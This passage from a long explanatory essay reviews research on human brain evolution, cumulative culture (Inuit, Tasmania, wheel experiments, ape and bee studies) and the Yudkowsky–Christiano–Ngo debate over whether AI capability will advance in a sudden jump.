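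Intelligence may have caused some of these changes. Better tools probably helped hominids get some of the richer food, and Klotz cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains die less often in the wild. If so, some of what made larger brains easier to sustain was itself a benefit of intelligence. Nobody has worked out how much, so we can't use the brain's fourfold growth to calculate the returns to intelligence.

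### Rivals, partners and nature

According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to deal with each other. Its supporters point out that species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex. If hominids were mostly trying to outwit their neighbours, their brains could have grown without the species getting better at anything else. A small advantage in intelligence might win a mate or a high rank, but only until the neighbours caught up. The fitness return on intelligence would then be high for reasons unrelated to tasks such as designing better computer chips.

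Correlations cannot settle this, because large groups might favour big brains or big brains might make large groups possible. Climate studies have a similar problem. Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, compared fossils from the past million years with reconstructions of past climates, but a climate that correlates with larger brains may not have caused their growth.

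González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to get around the problem with a mathematical model. A simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her learn skills, which she uses to obtain more energy. She may work against nature, alone or with a partner, compete against another individual, or team up with a partner against another pair. The researchers took the energy costs of brain tissue from published measurements, then searched for the mix of these four challenges that best produced a human-sized brain and body, about 1.3 kilograms and 50 kilograms for a woman.

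In the best match, 60 per cent of the challenges were against nature alone, 30 per cent were with a partner, 10 per cent were between groups and none were between individuals. Working with partners made brains smaller, since each could rely on the other's skills. Competition sometimes set off arms races, but these did not produce large brains that lasted. Once rivals became very skilled, energy was so hard to win that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile, and the simulated females bred early instead. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary on the model, McElreath (2018) explains that a competitor's gains in skill can cancel out one's own, whereas finding food in the wild does not get harder as one's skill improves.

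This result supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it suggests that bigger brains helped hominids deal with their environment and not just compete with their neighbours. The model produced the brains of *Homo sapiens* only if returns to skill diminished weakly, so that a young person who already knew a lot could still gain a good deal by learning more. Strongly diminishing returns fitted the smaller brains of earlier species. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept returns from diminishing strongly by giving skilled people more to learn from others, though the model doesn't include culture. Returns diminished in both cases, so brains can triple in size without constant or increasing returns.

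However, the model does not measure these returns independently. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) lists its 26 parameters. The modellers set five of them, including those for the returns to learning, by adjusting them until simulated people grew up roughly as real people do. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of few data that could test these values. They also compared the model's path with the fossil record. The final brain sizes match well, but simulated Neanderthals reach theirs too early, and the brain of simulated *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000 grams before it settles.

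A later version of the model seems to contradict Yudkowsky more directly. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) found that brains in the model grew as a by-product of selection for fertility. Only the number of mature egg follicles directly affected how many offspring a female had, but mutations that enlarged the brain also tended to leave her with more follicles later in life. An earlier analysis had concluded that selection must have acted on brain size itself, but it assumed that selection on other traits did not matter.

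The term "by-product" exaggerates the disagreement. The model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on follicles, so its assumptions rule out direct selection on the brain. But a simulated brain still has to bring in enough energy to be worth growing. Evolution in the model stops when no small change in how the body divides its energy would increase fitness, which is much the same balance that Yudkowsky assumes. A more serious problem for him is that the same returns can lead to very different brains, depending on the ancestor. Under the conditions that produce a human-sized brain from a large-bodied ancestor, the brain may collapse if the ancestor is small.

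### Did human brains stop growing?

If larger brains were still an advantage, something must have stopped them from growing further. Difficult childbirth is an obvious candidate, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky notes that this would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a person would be superintelligent. But many people with large heads were born safely, and he adds that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He therefore infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolution.

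On Tattersall and colleagues' figures, Neanderthal brains were on average 6 per cent larger than those of people today but smaller than those of Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*. González-Forero and Gardner's model can explain the Neanderthals' large brains without any difference in ability. In the model, such brains evolve if Neanderthals dealt with 80 per cent of their challenges alone, compared with 60 per cent for *Homo sapiens*, and so had fewer chances to rely on a partner's skills.

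The same figures imply that human brains have shrunk by about 11 per cent since the Pleistocene. Tattersall and colleagues treat the decline as real and conclude that modern thinking, which they link to the invention of language, departed from the trend towards larger brains. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago, but Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the following year and found no such drop. Tattersall's Pleistocene average comes from only 29 skulls, so a slightly different mix of men and women could shift it.

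A real decline in brain size would not mean that people had become less intelligent. More efficient brains could have been saving energy instead of doing more thinking, as in the lighting comparison once the house is bright enough. Yudkowsky considers this plausible for very recent history. It would mean that either the cognitive return on brain size or the fitness return on cognition had levelled off, and we can't tell which from skulls. A levelling-off in the fitness return would be little evidence about AI, because cleverer farmers might have no more children even while cleverer physicists still made more discoveries.

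### How quickly selection can work

Yudkowsky also argues from how long each stage of evolution took. On his rough dates, 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the later stage should have taken longer. He acknowledges that the fossils are arbitrary markers and that the amount of mental progress between them is unknown. He adds that selection pressure on intelligence may have risen so much that the shorter stage contained far more selection.

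He answers the second objection with two standard results about how a helpful mutation spreads. Suppose its carriers leave on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other individuals. A single new copy then has a probability of about 2*s* of eventually spreading to the whole population. Otherwise it dies out by chance, usually while very few individuals carry it. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

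A mutation with a 3 per cent fitness advantage (*s* = 0.03) has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that succeeds takes 2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03, or about 875 generations, to spread. At 23 years a generation, that is about 20,000 years.

| Advantage (*s*) | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 20,000 |
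| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 200,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2 million |

A mutation with a hundredth of another's advantage is a hundred times less likely to spread and takes a hundred times as long to do so. With an advantage of 0.03 per cent, it would need more time than has passed since Yudkowsky's date for *Homo erectus*. He concludes that the fitness gain from each successful mutation cannot have fallen very far, because otherwise brain evolution would have nearly stopped. If selection was intense, humans must be far smarter than chimpanzees, and the large total gain came from a large amount of selection. In his view, intense selection, steeply falling gains per mutation and a small difference between the two species could not all have occurred together.

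The limit applies to fitness, though, not intelligence. Suppose later mutations improved thinking by only a tenth as much as earlier ones, but success among hominids came to depend ten times as heavily on thinking. Each mutation would keep its 3 per cent advantage and spread just as fast, even though cognitive returns had fallen sharply. Yudkowsky admits that runaway sexual selection could work this way, if everyone wanted the cleverest available mate and being slightly cleverer brought a disproportionate reward. The more this happened, the lower he puts the returns, but he finds it too contrived to be the main explanation. González-Forero and Gardner's doubts about competition between individuals give him some support, but their model has no males, so it cannot test sexual selection.

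The formula also describes one new mutation at a time, whereas most traits depend on many genes. Selection can change such a trait by making existing variants more or less common, long before any of them reaches the whole population. The guppy breeders changed brain size within two generations, too fast for new mutations to have spread. Brain size can therefore respond to selection even if each variant has a tiny effect. Yudkowsky's floor is more plausible for new mechanisms that required a series of mutations, each useful only once the previous one was common.

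He offers another reason to doubt diminishing returns. If full language had been much harder to evolve than a simple form of it, chimpanzees should have had time to develop the simple form while hominids evolved the rest. None of the millions of poisonous species has left all the others behind, as humans have left every other living species behind in intelligence. That gap looks so wide today partly because humans' closest competitors went extinct recently. Before then, several hominid species usually lived at the same time, and brains grew independently in at least three lines. These extinctions don't explain why chimpanzees stayed so far behind, but chimpanzees may have faced much weaker selection for intelligence.

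### Planets without observers

Any species that studies its own evolution will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. It would find this even if intelligence appeared on only one planet in a trillion, because nobody exists on the others to notice its absence. The fact that humans evolved is therefore poor evidence that it was easy for evolution to produce them.

Yudkowsky draws on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, and earlier work by Robin Hanson, to ask where the difficulty might lie. They consider "hard steps", changes so unlikely that each would normally take longer than the time available on a planet. In an analogy, many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, one after another. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Nearly everyone fails, but the few who succeed will have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones.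 A lock's difficulty affects how many people open it in time but has little effect on when they do, because a hard lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of a short attempt. Successful lockpickers would average around fifty minutes a lock and have about fifty minutes left at the end.

If life on Earth passed through several hard steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over its history. The origin of life and the appearance of multicellular organisms fit this pattern, but the human line does not. If there were five hard steps in four billion years, the chance that a given one took less than five million years, about the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, is roughly 0.6 per cent. The chance that it took less than fifty million years, roughly the time from mouse-like ancestors to people, is about 6 per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that evolution from ape to human was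 probably about as easy as it looks, and that any hidden difficulty came much earlier. This result depends on disputed assumptions about how observers should allow for their own existence, and if no allowance is needed, there is no hidden difficulty to look for.

A step that was hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer. Animals almost never evolve freely rotating wheels, because a half-formed wheel is useless, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before making it. Yudkowsky expects engineers to find each stage of intelligence easier than natural selection did, though evolution has a long head start. He would be astonished if people took eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and then ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*. Evolution needed far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans, and by then most of the brain's structure was in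 place. His argument assumes that engineers would build something like the brain of *Homo erectus*. A system that matched the performance of *Homo erectus* by other means, as chess programs match people, might be no closer to the next stage.

### Offspring and extinction

Natural selection favours traits that increase an individual's offspring, even if they don't help the species last. Klotz argues that general intelligence may help individuals while endangering the species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without general intelligence. Klotz also cites a 2016 finding that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and produce smaller litters.

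Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of all species. Small animals with varied diets survived best, especially those that could shelter underground or in water, and researchers do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Mammal brains grew afterwards, as mammals moved into the ecological roles dinosaurs had left. People have acquired nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pandemics within about a century. Klotz calls this an "existential risk paradox", because general intelligence appears to be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it. He thinks even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence would inherit the problem, since any ability to reshape the world can exceed the ability to predict the consequences.

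The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because it sets one species against a lineage of many. Klotz acknowledges that it also suffers from survivorship bias, since countless simple species have died out too. He accepts the objection that no animal alive during the past mass extinctions could have understood what was happening, let alone deflected an asteroid. But he replies that nobody has yet shown that intelligence can prevent extinction, while it has already created new ways to cause it. He also suggests that the absence of any sign of alien civilisations might mean that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves. That absence is equally compatible with few such species ever having appeared, because unlikely steps towards intelligence had to happen first.

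Klotz's case is strongest against the assumption that whatever raises an individual's fitness also benefits its species. It is not evidence that returns to intelligence are low in the sense that matters for AI forecasts. A species can threaten its own existence with nuclear weapons only if intelligence has given it enormous power over its surroundings, and a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's was enough to give humans that power.

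## Did humans come to dominate through individual intelligence or accumulated culture?

Humans seem to have needed both individual intelligence and accumulated culture, and researchers disagree about which mattered more. Even with a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's, no one person could invent a kayak, let alone a nuclear weapon. People can make such things because of cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation learns from earlier ones and improves. If culture explains most of the human lead over other species, that lead is weaker evidence about what one smarter mind could achieve.

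### The cultural account

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Their main example is the Central Inuit, who lived through winters that averaged between −25 °C and −35 °C. They made clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. They had no trees for firewood, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks. They also lacked springy wood, so they made short bows and strengthened them by lashing sinew to the backs.

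In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two well-equipped ships to find the Northwest Passage, and ice trapped them off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Yet Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

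Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because 129 men needed far more food than Amundsen's crew of seven. It shows that ordinary human intelligence can fail without local knowledge. It does not show that a less intelligent animal could have used that knowledge, or that a far more intelligent one would have starved without it.

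The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because the same people lived in the same place with and without certain tools. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools but could not make them, and the population shrank. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their numbers grew.

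People often benefit from practices they don't understand. In Fiji, food taboos keep pregnant women away from fish that are likely to be toxic, but the women who follow the taboos give different reasons for them. Bitter manioc contains cyanide, which can do serious harm over the years in amounts too small to taste. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* cites it as a case where people have to follow a traditional way of processing food against their own judgement, because the root seems safe long before it is.

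However, copying does not automatically make a population better adapted. Suppose that knowing the right way to hunt brings in ten units of food and working it out uses up two, so a person who learns alone ends up with eight. Copiers skip this work and do better at first, so copying spreads. But as it spreads, more people copy from other copiers, and some of what they learn is out of date because the environment has changed. Copying stops spreading when only 80 per cent of copied information is right, because copiers then average eight units too. The population is no better off than before anyone copied.

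Boyd and colleagues conclude that copying raises the average only if it helps the population produce better information. It can do so by letting people work things out when that is easy and copy when it is hard. It also lets people start from the previous generation's best bow and adjust it, which is far easier than designing one from scratch. People can also copy whoever is most successful without knowing which of that person's habits cause the success.

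The keel of the West Greenland kayak shows how haphazard this can be. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer was trying to stop his kayak from veering while he aimed a gun. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern, like the rudder of a European ship, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him, but they were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline. There the plates turned out to steady the boat well enough for shooting, and hunters refined the design over the next fifty years. Reimer was clearly reasoning about the problem, but the younger hunters found the better position by accident.

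### The case for reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche*, gives individual reasoning a much larger role. Over many generations, prey animals evolve speed or armour and plants evolve poisons. A person who understands cause and effect can devise a trap, or a way to remove the poison, within a lifetime. Animals and plants cannot evolve new defences that fast, so people win the arms race.

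Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters lit a smoky fire at one entrance of a burrow and sealed the other entrances where they saw smoke escaping. They dug several holes without finding the animal. One man then tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow while his companions listened at the ground for the noise. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

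The story shows impressive reasoning, but we can't tell from a single hunt which tricks the men invented and which they had learned. Pinker thinks they did some of each. He also argues that practical knowledge, language and cooperation each made the other two more valuable, so he doesn't credit human dominance to lone geniuses. Boyd and colleagues, in turn, think people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning. The two sides mainly disagree about how tools improve. If Pinker is right, some people work out why a design is better and explain it to the rest. On the cultural account, people keep whatever works, and a design can become more sophisticated than anyone's understanding of it.

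In both accounts, the human advantage is speed. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited minds and no culture. Natural selection can produce very intricate behaviour, but it takes far longer.

### Toddlers and apes

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should beat apes at every kind of problem. If humans are specialised for culture, children should at first be ahead mainly in dealing with other people. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks, spread over several days, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and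 judging which of two quantities was larger. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and copying a solution an experimenter had demonstrated.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward (physical) | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration (social) | 86% | 10% | 7% |
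| Communication (social) | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze (social) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did no better than chimpanzees on physical problems, although their brains were already more than twice as large. They did far better on social problems, as the cultural account predicts. Much of that lead comes from learning by demonstration, which was tested with only three trials per participant. Without those trials, the lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

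Although the physical scores were equal overall, children did better when they had to infer a hidden cause, such as which cup held a reward from the noise it made. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability might therefore be to understand unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Pinker's account about as well as Boyd's. The tests may also have favoured the children because humans designed and ran them. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, since the apes were bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects.

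Age is a bigger problem for any conclusion about returns to intelligence. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of development ahead. Human adults would far outperform chimpanzees on physical problems. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to what children absorb from their culture, but brain maturation could also produce it, and testing at one age cannot separate the two explanations. Social skill alone is clearly not enough to produce technology. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks of this kind, though worse on physical ones, and have no technology.

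### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues tested whether a design can improve without anyone understanding it better. French students used a computer to choose where to place a weight on each of the four spokes of a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre arrangement can help it start faster. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and passed the settings and speeds from the last two to the next student in the chain.

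On the last attempt, the first students' wheels took about 29 seconds on average and the fifth students' took about 25. The fastest possible time was about 23 seconds. Each student then saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.5, so the wheels had improved without the students understanding them any better.

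In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels were no faster. Only six of the 56 students who received a theory got one that covered both relevant factors. Those who received a theory about just one factor tried a narrower range of settings and understood the other factor less well than students who received no theory.

François Osiurak's team in Lyon objected to the test of understanding because it let students answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, an answer that was never correct. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team's account of its study, suggests that students may have expected this answer to be right about a third of the time. The team built a copy of the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. This time, understanding rose along with speed. In a later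 experiment, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. Their wheels and understanding still improved, which suggests that they filled the gaps by reasoning.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the wheel experiment, with 90 participants in Gothenburg. The wheels improved in much the same way in all three studies, coming close to the maximum speed by the fourth generation. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the experiment records what people do and can't reveal how they think.

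The French results still show that a chain of people can improve a design without becoming better at explaining it, but not that they can do so without intelligence, since even students with poor test scores placed the weights sensibly far more often than chance would predict. The wheel also has only two factors to get right, so a chain of five people can nearly perfect it by trial and error. A hunting bow has many more, so it is harder to understand, but understanding it is also more useful for deciding what to try.

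### Tasmania and the size of the crowd

On the cultural account, a population's size should affect its technology, because more people means more lucky improvements to copy. Joseph Henrich expressed this as a formula in 2004. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount *a*, but copies vary by an amount *b*, and a few turn out better than the original. In a population of *N* people, average skill changes each generation by

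−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

If *a* is seven times *b*, a skill improves in any population above about 620 people. If the skill is harder to copy and *a* is nine times *b*, it improves only in populations above about 4,500. A population between these sizes would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. The island had perhaps 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. Over the millennia, Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and their toolkit was much simpler than those on the mainland. Henrich argued that there were too few of them to maintain their harder skills.

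Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the Tasmanians may have had the tools they needed. If hunting other animals brought in more food for the effort, giving up fishing was sensible. The Polar Inuit's loss of tools is harder to explain this way, because they took the tools up again as soon as they could. But they lost them in a single epidemic, so their case is evidence that knowledge can die with the people who hold it, rather than that small populations slowly forget.

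In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tool. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times the people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tool, an elasticity of about 0.3. The pattern has large exceptions. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43.

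Studies of hunter-gatherers on land have often found no such link. Mark Collard and colleagues compared 20 of these societies in 2005 and found that the risk of running out of food predicted differences in their toolkits, while population size did not. Defenders of the cultural account reply that a society's population is the wrong measure if its members also learn from neighbouring societies. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody recorded how many people each toolmaker could learn from.

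Laboratory studies avoid this problem. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, reports that groups are more likely to build on earlier solutions if they are larger or only partly connected, and if members can teach or talk. So population size can matter, though it may not explain Tasmania. Even in Henrich's formula, the returns to population size diminish, since each doubling adds the same amount to progress per generation.

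### Copying what one cannot invent

In 2011 Boyd and colleagues knew of no convincing case in which animals had learned from each other and built up a skill too complex for any of them to learn alone. Two experiments published in 2024 narrowed the gap between humans and other animals. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts. To open it, an ape had to hold a drawer open, put a wooden ball inside and push the drawer shut. None of 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one ape in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to do it.

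Alice Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees, whose brains have no more than about a million neurons. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one to reach sugar water in a puzzle box. Colonies left alone with the box for up to 24 days never solved it. The researchers could train bees to do it only by temporarily rewarding the first step. Of 15 untrained bees that each shared the box with a trained one, five learned the whole sequence without that extra reward.

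Humans are therefore not the only animals that can learn a skill they couldn't invent themselves, and doing so doesn't require a large brain. But people designed both boxes and taught the first animals to open them, and neither experiment showed animals improving a technique over generations.

Low copying accuracy may explain why other animals don't accumulate culture. The biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland found in simulations that small gains in accuracy could start cumulative culture, while inventing entirely new skills hardly mattered. Suppose one person teaches a skill to a second, who teaches it to a third, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. On average, the chain lasts 1/(1 − *p*) steps, counting the one that fails. It lasts 10 steps at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 steps at 95 per cent and 100 steps at 99 per cent. Improving accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent would extend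 it only from 2 steps to 2.2.

A steady improvement in copying could therefore have brought sudden gains in culture. The gains look less sudden if we count errors instead of successes, because halving the error rate always doubles the length of the chain. Most teachers also have more than one pupil. If each has two and 60 per cent of pupils succeed, each skilled person trains 1.2 others on average. The skill can then spread and last indefinitely, just as the chain reaction in Fermi's pile could sustain itself once *k* had passed one.

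However, each skill has its own threshold. Children copy stone-throwing more easily than bow-making, so a species whose copying slowly improved might acquire lasting skills one at a time, in many small jumps instead of one large one.

### A gain that cannot be repeated?

Yudkowsky sets out an argument against his own position. If humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees by crossing a threshold in communication, a smarter mind might not gain a similar lead over humans, because humans have already crossed it. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans share what they learn. Attributing more of the moon landing to population size and writing leaves less to attribute to better brains. He compares this to a portfolio of stocks and bonds that returned 20 per cent overall, where a higher return on the stocks implies a lower return on the bonds.

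Credit for human dominance can be divided between intelligence and culture only if their effects add together, but each probably increases the effect of the other. Yudkowsky imagines a critic objecting that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would still never understand linear algebra. Suppose a group with neither human intelligence nor culture achieves 1 unit, a group with only one of them achieves 2, and a group with both achieves 100. Removing either from the last group loses 98 units, so the 100 can't be split into a share for each. A forecaster needs to know how much more intelligence adds when culture is already present, and a comparison with chimpanzees doesn't measure that.

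Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only about 1 per cent of the way past the communication threshold. People spend years teaching skills that computers could copy in moments, and nobody can duplicate Einstein a thousand times and link the copies' thoughts. But he grants that the first 1 per cent could matter more than the other 99. A thousand people who share a little might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, yet even perfect sharing might not let a thousand people outdo a hundred million who share a little. He cites the printing press as evidence that gains continue after the first step, since it seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the Industrial Revolution came three centuries after the press and had many other causes.

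Another version of the argument places the threshold in abstract thought. People can grasp ideas that chimpanzees apparently can't, such as the number 37, so perhaps they can grasp anything thinkable. Yudkowsky considers this version much weaker, because a person who couldn't learn linear algebra could still, with endless time and paper, simulate von Neumann's brain by hand without coming to understand linear algebra.

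The archaeological and anthropological evidence also counts against a single threshold. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that human cultural abilities evolved in steps as hunter-gatherers began to live in fluid networks of camps with many unrelated people. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes how ways of passing on skills grew more complex over 3.3 million years. If there were many steps, it would be odd if a species as young as ours had already taken the last one. Yudkowsky finds this extremely hard to believe, but the age of a species doesn't show how large any remaining gains would be.

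### What AI inherits

AI systems learn from human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of generations. The cultural account therefore explains how an AI could quickly reach the edge of human knowledge without being unusually intelligent. The account gives less reason to expect the AI to keep advancing as quickly beyond that point, because it can benefit from absorbing this existing knowledge only once.

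The inheritance is also incomplete. The Polar Inuit remembered kayaks but could not build them, and an AI that has read about a craft may be in a similar position until it has practised. Existing theories can also mislead, as they did for the students with the wheel. If many AIs learn from the same books, they may all overlook the same possibilities.

A developer can also copy a trained AI exactly, so a skill that one system has learned need never die out, and a million copies can have it the same day. In the terms of Lewis and Laland's argument, *p* is 1. Combining skills that separate systems have learned is harder, but AIs could still share knowledge far more fully than people do. An account that credits culture with human success therefore suggests that large numbers of well-connected AIs could be formidable even if none was much smarter than a person.

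But perfect copying does not create anything new. In Henrich's formula, it reduces *a* to zero because nothing is lost, and *b* to zero because no copy is better than the original, so everyone reaches the level of the best and stays there. To improve further, AIs would have to produce variations deliberately and find out which ones worked, which for a medicine or a machine can mean waiting for a physical test.

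If humans came to dominate mainly through individual reasoning, a smarter AI could gain an advantage without a large population of copies. Pinker's arms race is the worrying precedent, since armadillos had no time to evolve a defence against the vine. People facing an AI would be better placed than armadillos because they can also invent a response within days or years. The AI's advantage would then depend on how much faster and better it reasoned than they did, which the human victory over other animals does not measure.

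## Does the rapid rise of humans mean AI will advance in a jump?

The rapid rise of humans does not by itself mean AI will advance in a jump, or discontinuity, which is an advance far beyond the earlier trend. Humans pulled away from other apes very quickly by evolutionary standards, but natural selection differs from AI development in ways that could explain the speed. General measures of AI ability have shown no large jump so far, although progress has been fast and has sped up.

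### The argument from apes

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the evidence that people usually give for a jump. Our ape-like ancestors were no more capable than chimpanzees, and within a geologically short time their descendants had language, art and science and dominated the world. The argument runs as follows:

1. Within a few million years, humans became vastly more capable than other apes.
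2. Their brains changed only modestly. They roughly tripled in size but kept the same main parts.
3. So a modest change to a mind can bring an enormous gain in what it can do.
4. AI developers also improve their systems through modest changes.
5. So one of those changes may bring an enormous gain, with little warning from earlier systems.

The first premise depends on what we measure. People are better than chimpanzees at most of the things chimpanzees need to do, but by a far smaller margin than at building rockets. The third premise is also doubtful, because farming and science appeared long after the human brain had reached its present size. But most of the dispute has been about the inference from apes to AI, which assumes that developers find improvements in much the way natural selection did.

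### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) answered that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection did not favour skill at it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes this reply at length and calls it the "changing selection pressures" argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual progress.

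A chimpanzee's success depends on tasks that have little to do with designing tools, doing science or passing on knowledge. There must be some overlap, or humans would never have evolved. But simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at these things without helping them leave more offspring. Once circumstances changed and these abilities began to improve fitness, selection could produce the easy improvements in quick succession. Technology would then appear to jump even though fitness changed gradually.

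Christiano argues that natural selection can't favour skills for their value to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, and a person who passes on knowledge barely benefits, even though the group gains enormously. He is replying to the objection that selection always favours fitness, and that taking over the world is very good for fitness.

AI developers, in contrast, want useful systems at every stage. If general reasoning makes a system more useful, they will look for it early and accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. The first general systems should therefore be weak. Before a world-changing AI arrives, slightly worse versions should already have changed the world. Features that nobody is trying to improve could still change suddenly, but Christiano thinks progress in usefulness is "much more likely to be linear".

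He also argued that the human case provides only limited evidence about intelligence. Suppose that, before looking at apes, you thought there was a 30 per cent chance that shifting selection pressures would produce a sudden rise even if intelligence itself improves smoothly. The sudden rise is then at most 3.3 times (1 divided by 0.3) as likely if intelligence is inherently jumpy as if it isn't. If you started at even odds, you should end up at most 77 per cent confident that it is jumpy.

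### Could apes have been bred for culture?

Ngo turned the dispute into two questions. He gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30 per cent chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. One reader pointed out that if Christiano needs both to be true, he has about a 15 per cent chance of being right on these figures. Ngo had still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff because, he said, each further layer of argument made him less sure that he was asking the right question.

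Ngo considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave 45 per cent to selection not having directly favoured cultural skills, the reason that best fits Christiano's reply. Language is useless without a listener, and listeners may be deceived or give nothing in return. But altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives. Ngo gave 40 per cent to culture not being very useful until a species has good general and social skills, and 15 per cent to cultural skills being too complex for less capable species to acquire. If either of these last two reasons is right, even a breeder selecting for culture might see little progress for a long time and then a great deal at once.

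Rohin Shah objected that simple changes to apes must have existed, since humans evolved. In his view, the result depends on which trait the process selects for, not how clever the process is. Even developers as blind as natural selection would make gradual progress in usefulness if they kept choosing the more useful system. He compared the human case to a physics student who needs abstract algebra for a research project and learns it quickly because of years of related mathematics. The student's algebra improves in a jump only because the student had been working on physics until then.

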